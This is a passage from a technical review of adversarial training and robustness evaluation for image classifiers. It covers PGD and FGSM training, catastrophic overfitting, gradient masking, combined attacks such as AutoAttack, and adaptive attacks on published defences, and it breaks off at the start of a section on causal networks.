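When further steps stop lowering the accuracy, the attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples that exist, or it may be stuck. Wong and colleagues distinguished these cases for two small MNIST networks by using a mixed-integer linear programming solver to compute their exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. For a PGD-trained network, the attack with 50 steps and ten starts gave an accuracy of 97.7%, compared with the exact value of 96.7%. For a network trained with one-step attacks, the attack gave 97.5%, compared with an exact 96.8%. The attack therefore overstated robust accuracy by one percentage point or less. The problem was too large for the solver at a budget of 0.3, and the experiment doesn't show how large the gap is at that budget or on colour photographs.

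More steps also help little if the gradients themselves mislead the attack, a problem known as gradient masking.

### Training with one step

Testing with a single attack step somewhat overstates a model's robustness, and training with one can produce a model with no robustness. Single-step training with FGSM is still tempting because it needs only two forward and backward passes per batch, while ten-step PGD training needs eleven.

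When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets, the networks overfitted to those examples, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness against PGD. They call this label leaking, a term from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial machine learning at scale* (2016). FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, so a network can learn to recognise the perturbations that go with each label and use them to classify the image. At small budgets the loss is often nearly linear within the allowed region, so FGSM and PGD reach similar points and one step is a reasonable choice.

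The failure can be sudden. Wong and colleagues named it catastrophic overfitting, and in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked it while training a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Training seemed to work for about 22 epochs. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A researcher who measured only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement.

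The explanation of Andriushchenko and Flammarion starts from the fact that FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed region. They measured how far a model is from this ideal by comparing the gradient at an image x with the gradient at a random nearby point x + η:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM. During the epoch of the collapse, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the clean image then gave almost no information about the rest of the region, so FGSM was no longer an effective attack, and training against it no longer taught the network to resist effective attacks.

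Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one layer of four filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so tiny random changes switched many of the network's units on or off. When they set this filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the problem to particular filters.

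One-step training still fails in this way with recent code and hardware. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with FGSM as a baseline. Under PGD-20 at 8/255, the four FGSM-trained models had 0.00% to 0.01% robust accuracy, while PGD-trained models of the same designs had 22% to 47%. The FGSM-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 still had 87.2% accuracy on clean images and resisted about 89% of random perturbations at the smallest scale in the study, so neither measurement would have exposed the failure.

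### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues found that a small change could rescue one-step training. They first moved each image to a random point within the budget, then took the FGSM step from there and clipped the result. They tested each CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
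| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps (PGD-7) | | 82.5% | 50.7% |

"Fast is better than free" concludes that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This overstates the one-step method's robustness, because PGD-7 has 4.6 percentage points higher robust accuracy in the paper's own comparison. However, the one-step model took about 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 minutes for the PGD-7 model.

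Researchers disagree about why the random start works. Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples need to cover the whole allowed region, whereas plain FGSM only produces its corners, where every pixel has moved by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but moving every finished perturbation to a corner. The model reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for unmodified PGD-10. Training only on corners therefore does no harm, as long as the attack takes several steps to choose the corner.

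Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d pixel values, they proved that the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most

√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the formula gives a perturbation length of about 7.1√d, compared with 8√d for plain FGSM. The shorter step is more accurate because the gradient approximates the loss better over short distances. With α = 16, the setting at which the training of Wong and colleagues collapsed, the formula gives 8√d again. As a further check, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the random start and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, practically the same as the 45.6% with a random start, while full-length FGSM reached 36.4%.

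*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a third account. It reports that, in its experiments, the random start helped the network recover from collapses but did not prevent them. To test this, the researchers trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The model repeatedly collapsed and recovered, and it stayed robust without a random start. One-step training with a random start but without switching to PGD failed after about 15,000 batches.

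*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that a later method, N-FGSM, prevents the collapse by omitting the projection and making the perturbations stronger. This fits poorly with the idea that shorter perturbations prevent the collapse. The paper also concludes that existing methods do not adequately explain the mechanism. Perturbation length may be one of several influences.

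The random start also has limits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 but did not prevent it.

Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness, but often with a large loss of clean or robust accuracy. When Wong and colleagues did this with plain FGSM, robust accuracy was 38.9% and clean accuracy only 71.1%. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at a budget of 16/255, one-step training with a random start and early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy, while PGD-10 reached 30.7%.

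### Other ways to make training cheaper

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their diagnosis into a remedy. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the gradient alignment falls:

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10, even at 32/255 or over 200 epochs. Robustness still declined slightly after the first 30 epochs, which suggests that the gradual robust overfitting of PGD training is a separate problem. The main drawback is that reducing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. That is roughly six passes per batch, so GradAlign saves less than half the computation of PGD-10.

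FreeAT, or "free" adversarial training, gets an attack step and a weight update from the same backward pass. It takes full-length attack steps and uses each batch several times in a row. The perturbation carries over from one use to the next, even when the batch changes. FreeAT goes through the training data fewer times to limit total computation.

Much of FreeAT's advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues gave every method a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the original code, FreeAT took about 11 hours to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PGD-7 took about 83. With the improvements, both took about 17 minutes, and one-step training with a random start took about six. The improved versions also used a different network, so the schedule and arithmetic don't account for the whole speedup. FreeAT sped up the least because it still needed 80 epochs,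 while PGD-7 needed ten.

FreeAT and two-step PGD training can also suffer catastrophic overfitting, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that nearly all the methods they compared performed equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, so there is little reason to use many steps at small budgets. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, it collapsed after three epochs with a random start but did not collapse without one, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. This may have been chance, because they had not repeated the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

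Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced friendly adversarial training, which keeps the small steps of PGD but stops the attack on each image a set number of steps, τ, after the model first mislabels it. The attack takes at most ten steps. Early in training, most images need only a few, and the average rises automatically as the model becomes more robust.

They stop early because a full-length attack can push an image far into another class's region, where it mixes with clean images of that class and makes training harder. Raising τ above about 2 lowered clean accuracy further and brought no clear gain in robustness. At 8/255, their large CIFAR-10 model had 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under PGD-20. Its clean accuracy was two points higher than that of the model from Mądry and colleagues, with about the same robustness. The two models come from separate studies, so differences in training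 settings may explain part of the gain.

### Why researchers train with few steps and test with many

Attack steps add more computation to training than to testing, because training repeats them for every image in every epoch, while a test attacks each image once. Training on CIFAR-10 with PGD-40 instead of PGD-10 would raise the number of passes from 60.5 million to 225.5 million. A 40-step test on the 10,000 test images takes only about 400,000 passes, less than 1% of the number for PGD-10 training. Even 100 steps from 20 starting points would take about 20 million.

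A weak attack also does less harm in training than in testing. Each image gets a new random start in every epoch, so the attack may later find a perturbation it missed. Wong and colleagues suggest that rough attacks are good enough for training, but that tests should use many steps and several restarts. Even in training, the rough attack must still work against the current model, or training can fail catastrophically.

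Another reason to make the test attack stronger than the training attack is that a model may have learned to resist only the perturbations it saw in training, as the FGSM-trained models did. A test with the same attack can't detect this.

The usual labels follow from these considerations:

| Label | Typical use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | Training on CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, steps of 2/255 at 8/255 |
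| PGD-10 | Training on CIFAR-10 | Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, at 8/255 |
| PGD-20 | Testing on CIFAR-10 | Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, steps of 2/255 at 8/255 |
| PGD-40 | Training and testing on MNIST | Mądry and colleagues, steps of 0.01 at 0.3 |

Researchers do not always follow these habits. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir followed them for their baselines, but their own method makes each training example with 100 steps of a noisy search. The resulting ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 still has only 32.5% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-10 baseline. Step counts are of little use for comparing these two methods because they search for different things. The noisy search has no ℓ∞ limit and instead balances the loss against the squared ℓ2 distance. The training also aims at robustness to random perturbations, and the model did better than the baseline on those.

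### What the path of an attack reveals

A PGD attack produces an image at every step, and researchers normally look only at the last one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path. He trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested them with PGD-20 from three starting points:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at ε = 0.1 | Robust at ε = 0.2 |
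|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-20, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD-20, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, he then recorded the loss at every step, the cosine between successive gradients, and the first step at which the model misclassified the image. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step on all three models. A loss that is still rising at the end means that the attack has too few steps, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the attack has found the peak. In the one-pixel example with α = 2, the loss is −1 at every step and the attack never reaches the peak at zero.

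Durgule also concludes that loss curves do not distinguish strong models from weak ones, but the evidence doesn't support this because the losses and accuracies were measured at different attack budgets. The final losses of the two PGD-trained models, measured under attacks at ε = 0.1, differed by only 0.05, while their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. At ε = 0.1, the robust accuracies are 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar loss curves would be expected. A fair test would compare losses and accuracies at the same budget.

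At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2, which was more robust at both budgets. So a gradient that changes direction between steps does not prove that a model is weak. This is compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's findings, because a changing gradient makes training fail when the attack has only one step, but an attack with 20 steps can follow the changes.

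Durgule considers the first step with a wrong label the clearest of the three signals. It sets the ordinary model apart, since most of that model's images failed after a single step. The two PGD-trained models must differ less at this budget, because their accuracies imply that roughly 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images are still classified correctly after all 20 steps. The study covers only one small network and one set of images.

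### What "PGD-40" leaves out

The label "PGD-40" gives the number of steps but not their size or the budget. With steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, as on MNIST, 40 steps can't cross the allowed region, but with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, they could cross it five times. In the one-pixel example, 40 steps of size 4 achieve nothing.

The attack's loss and number of restarts affect the measured accuracy even when everything else stays the same. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST model with 40 steps. Its accuracy was 93.2% with the usual cross-entropy loss, 94.0% with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct label and a wrong one, and 92.7% when the attack aimed at specific wrong labels. Running the cross-entropy attack from 20 starting points lowered it to 90.4%. The budget can matter far more. Doubling ε cut the Fashion-MNIST model's robust accuracy from 73.0%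 to 8.4%. A robust accuracy figure for PGD-40 therefore means little unless the researchers also state the norm, budget, step size, loss and number of restarts.

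## How does the choice of attacks change the measured robustness?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so a weak attack set makes a model look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a claim of robustness is true only if no attack succeeds, so a single successful attack refutes it.

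Random changes to the input are an especially weak test of robustness. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of triggering a failure, whereas an attacker would search for one deliberately.

### Combining several attacks

Suppose a model classifies ten test images correctly. Attack 1 fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack 2 on images 4 to 7.

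| Measure | Images fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1–4 | 60% |
| Attack 2 | 4–7 | 60% |
| Mean of the two attacks | | 60% |
| Worst case for each image | 1–7 | 30% |

If an attacker can try both attacks on every image, the model classifies only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly. The resulting 30% is a better estimate of robust accuracy than the higher figure from either attack alone.

Now add a third attack that fools the model only on image 4. It leaves 90% accuracy, so the mean rises from 60% to 70%, but the worst case stays at 30%. To see why this always holds, write c(a, x) = 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. For N images, the per-image worst case is

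(1/N) Σₓ minₐ c(a, x)

Adding an attack can only lower the minimum over attacks for an image or leave it unchanged. The mean over attacks rises whenever the new attack is weaker than the current average, so a researcher can raise a model's mean by adding ineffective attacks.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named the per-image method attack bundling and warned against reporting only the most successful attack. If 100 attacks each fool a model on a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under any one attack but 0% when every attack is tried on every image. Carlini and colleagues write that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image worst case.

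Random restarts are a form of bundling too, since each start is a separate attack. Bundling saves computation because the program can stop working on an image once one attack succeeds. Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks before using one. Goodfellow notes that this may be unrealistic for someone who has little time or cannot query the model. A white-box attacker, however, can run all the trials on a private copy.

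### The norm and the budget

For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each allow perturbations that the other excludes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Training only on ℓ∞ perturbations does not include such concentrated changes, and Athalye and colleagues note that it gives only limited robustness in other norms.

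An attack designed for one norm is also a poor test of robustness in another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this mistake in the original tests of k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a defence that deliberately makes gradients useless. Its designers reported accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget, but some of their attacks minimised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Such an attack can concentrate most of the perturbation on a few sensitive pixels and exceed the ℓ∞ limit there.

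The budget can change the result even more. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested JEM-10, a classifier that also models the images themselves. Its accuracy was 48.0% at a budget of 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, partly because the curve can reveal a faulty attack. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is not working.

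### The loss that the attack maximises

A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct label y is then

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. This certainty may have nothing to do with robustness. Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, and the first is correct, with probability 0.84. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly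 zero, and PGD doesn't move.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of a published CIFAR-10 network's gradient was zero, and that PGD with cross-entropy barely reduced the network's accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant left all predictions unchanged but made the same attack much stronger.

A margin loss avoids the softmax function. The usual version comes from Carlini and Wagner:

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

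It is positive exactly when a wrong label has the highest score, so it measures directly what the attacker wants. Cross-entropy doesn't, as the BETA method's example of a high loss without an error showed. The margin still depends on the scale of the logits, however, and extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the largest logit, z₍₁₎, and the third largest, z₍₃₎:

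DLR(x, y) = (max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

They call this the difference of logits ratio. In the three-class example, multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin from −2 to −200 but leaves the ratio at −2/3.

Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, an improved version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the ratio loss. On individual models, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the ratio loss did, and never more than five points lower.

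Targeting particular wrong labels can also make an attack stronger. An untargeted attack often works mainly by lowering the score of the correct label, while a targeted attack raises the score of a chosen wrong label. Croce and Hein compared the two on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted attack was stronger on 35. On one CIFAR-10 model, it lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%.

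The Carlini-Wagner attack, often written C&W, is something different from PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin, although tables of results may use similar labels for both. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss within it. The C&W attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by maximising

L(x′, y) − λ ‖x′ − x‖

The number λ sets the penalty on larger perturbations. The program raises λ after a successful attack, to look for a smaller perturbation, and lowers it after a failed one. This gives a distance for each image. Sorting these distances gives the accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

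### Attacks that need no gradients

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar to the target as possible, because the attack depends on the two models making similar mistakes. Even two models with the same architecture may not be similar enough if their training started from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues write that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

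Query attacks work on the target model itself. Some estimate the gradient from the model's scores by measuring how the loss changes when the input moves slightly in various directions. Others try random changes and keep those that raise the loss. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label and moves along the boundary between classes to search for an adversarial example closer to the original input. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks like these may require more than 100,000 queries.

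White-box attacks such as PGD should do at least as well as gradient-free attacks, so if a gradient-free attack fools the model on many images where PGD failed, the model's gradients are probably misleading.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are of little use for finding them. Training can cause this by accident, as it did in the FGSM-trained networks that collapsed. Those networks resisted one-step attacks but not PGD, so masking can stop one attack without affecting another.

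Athalye and colleagues studied masking caused by a defence's own design, which they call obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

Thermometer encoding is a simple example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, but crossing a threshold changes it abruptly, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. To get around it, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the prediction with the real encoding but substitutes a smooth function when computing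 the gradient. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the encoding's designers had measured 50% accuracy, and an attack using BPDA reduced it to 0%.

Combining the encoding with adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy to 80%, but the new attack lowered the figure to 30%. In the same study, the PGD-trained model from Mądry and colleagues reached 47% robust accuracy without the encoding. The encoding weakened the attack that generated the training examples, so the network learned to resist only weak perturbations.

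Athalye and colleagues list five observations that suggest masking:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | The longer attack can correct its direction, so it is probably stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| An attack without a limit doesn't reach 100% success | It could replace the image with one from another class |
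| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A search guided by useful gradients should find them first |
| A larger budget doesn't increase success | It includes every perturbation that the smaller budget allowed |

Mądry and colleagues included all of these tests in their original evaluation of PGD training, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate their claims.

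The signs on this list can suggest that a model masks gradients, but their absence does not rule it out. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, yet researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Even TRADES, a standard training method, may need checking. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, cites evidence that TRADES masks gradients for certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

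### Models that draw random samples

If a classifier draws random numbers for each prediction, its gradient changes from one run to the next. An attack that uses a single draw follows a direction that suits those particular numbers, and the next draw may undo the damage. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ:

∇ₓ E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_{rᵢ}(x), y)

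Here f_r is the classifier with its random numbers fixed at r. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is +0.1, and the gradients from individual random draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 20 draws has the right sign 67% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 84% of the time. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 gradient computations, compared with 100 for one draw per step.

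Stochastic activation pruning, one of the ICLR defences, randomly switched off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it only with single gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 by averaging ten gradients per step and correcting a numerical instability. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, but expectation over transformation (EOT) lowered the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

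Restarts can also exaggerate an attack's success when the model's output is partly random. A model that errs by chance on one run in twenty will eventually mislabel almost any image if the attacker keeps trying. For the resizing defence, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Goodfellow suggests choosing the adversarial example that does best on average over several runs.

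Gradient-free attacks are no substitute for averaging over a model's randomness. Carlini and colleagues say that randomised models are the most common kind to defeat these attacks, because a change in the score could come from either the perturbation or the noise.

### Long computations and likelihoods

Some defences process an image through many steps before they classify it. PixelDefend, another of the ICLR defences, uses a generative model to replace the input with a nearby image to which the model assigns a higher probability. Attacking the whole system requires computing gradients through every step, as if the steps were layers of a very deep network.

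The gradient through a long chain of steps is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 increases it almost 14,000-fold. Computing the exact gradient also takes a lot of time and memory, because the program normally has to keep the intermediate results of every step. PixelDefend dismissed an end-to-end attack for these reasons and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the purification normally but computed the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged. Their attack reduced the accuracy to 9%, even with this crude approximation.

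More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Their computation is long and involves random draws. *Auto-ART* describes work showing that evaluations with single trials and flawed gradients had inflated the measured robustness of these purifiers, and that versions which take a majority vote over several trials also collapse under better attacks.

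Classifiers based on likelihood can have vanishing gradients even without a long chain. In a generative classifier, the logits are log-likelihoods, and for many models the log-likelihood of an image is a sum over its pixel values. If the log-likelihoods for two classes differ by only 0.05 per value, they differ by about 154 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The probability of the less likely class is then around 10⁻⁶⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient disappears just as it did when the logits were multiplied by 100.

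Attacking a generative classifier can also take a lot of computation. The variational classifier from Li and colleagues draws ten sets of hidden variables for each class by default. With ten classes, one prediction requires 100 reconstructions of the input, so averaging over 20 predictions requires 2,000 reconstructions per attack step. Running the same PGD attack on this model and on an ordinary PGD-trained network may therefore give a tight bound for the ordinary network and a very loose one for the generative classifier.

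### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack because they thought too many evaluations depended on the tester's skill in choosing attack settings. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD with cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them at set checkpoints if the loss isn't rising often enough, and then continues from the best point so far. It takes 100 steps.
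- APGD-T uses the same search with a targeted version of the logits ratio. It attacks each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong labels. It uses the gradients of the logits.
- Square Attack is a random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four of its attacks, so it measures the worst case for each image. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, the measured accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than ten points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation.

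Five of the CIFAR-10 results, at budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031, show how differently the four attacks can behave:

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | Mean | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 46.7% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
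| The network with near-zero gradients | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| A k-WTA network | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| A 2020 defence with 93.5% clean accuracy | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

On the PGD-trained model, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and combining the attacks lowers accuracy only slightly further, so cross-entropy is an adequate loss for this model. On the 2020 defence, the same cross-entropy attack leaves 89.5% accuracy, while the targeted attack reduces it to zero. Researchers who used only APGD-CE would conclude that this defence was twice as robust as PGD training. The mean across attacks is also misleading, because it gives the broken defence a robust accuracy of 31.3%.

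No attack was the strongest on every model. APGD-T was most often the strongest on colour images, but Square Attack was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST models. FAB-T did not reduce the k-WTA network's accuracy below its clean value of 79.3%.

Croce and Hein had to change the suite for classifiers with random components. They averaged 20 gradients per step in APGD and 20 predictions per query in Square Attack. They left out FAB because it returns points very close to the boundary between classes, where a little noise can restore the correct label. The resulting accuracies were lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than ten percentage points in seven.

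AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, diverse attacks and automatic convergence checks, but says that researchers often measure robustness improperly.

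### When a fixed suite is not enough

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack. Its settings are fixed in advance, and it searches only for inputs that the model mislabels. To design an adaptive attack, researchers study a particular defence and identify which part makes the usual attacks fail.

Tramèr and colleagues applied this method to 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive tests, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the originals, and most consisted of ordinary gradient steps with a better loss function.

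The attack on k-WTA illustrates the process. This defence keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus separated by jumps, and the gradient describes only the plateau the image is on. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack's successes seemed due to chance. They then plotted the loss near clean images and found the plateaus. Their final attack estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. This resembles EOT, except that the randomness is in the attack rather than the model.

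The designers of an adversarially trained k-WTA network claimed 50.0% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 0.16%. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a k-WTA network, possibly a different variant, only to 18.5%. It exposed most of the false robustness, but a reader relying on it alone would still have concluded that the network was partly robust.

Attacks on defences that reject suspicious inputs need a different objective. One of the 13 defences adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. This test detects the standard C&W attack because that attack stops close to the boundary between classes, where noise easily changes the prediction. It also detects standard PGD, which makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong label. Adding EOT to PGD doesn't correct the excessive confidence.

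Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

so that the altered image had nearly the same logits as a genuine one. The designers had claimed that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. With one source of noise it detected 17% of these, and with ten sources 10%. After Tramèr and colleagues averaged the new objective over the noise, it detected none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

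They conclude that no program can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Researchers have still tried to automate more of the evaluation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents AutoAE, which assembles its own combination from AutoAttack's components. *Auto-ART* describes RDI, a measure based on how well a network's internal features separate the classes, which requires no attack. It is about 30 times faster than PGD, but it does not prove that adversarial examples are absent. *Auto-ART* calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

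For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest known accuracy under any attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend that later papers use the lower figure. For example, if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a better attack reduced that to 80%, comparisons should cite 80%.

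## How is PGD training built into causal networks?

Designers of causal networks usually keep the PGD attack as it is and add terms to the loss used to update the weights. These terms are meant to make the network rely less on backgrounds, lighting and other features that only correlate with the label. When researchers removed the terms and kept PGD, robust accuracy fell by about two percentage points in two designs, but in a third it mostly stayed the same or rose.

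### The causal graph behind CausalAdv

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, set out to explain adversarial examples in causal terms. They are a different team from the one that developed TRADES. They drew their causal graph from background knowledge, because learning a graph from data is difficult for images:

```
content → image ← style
content → label
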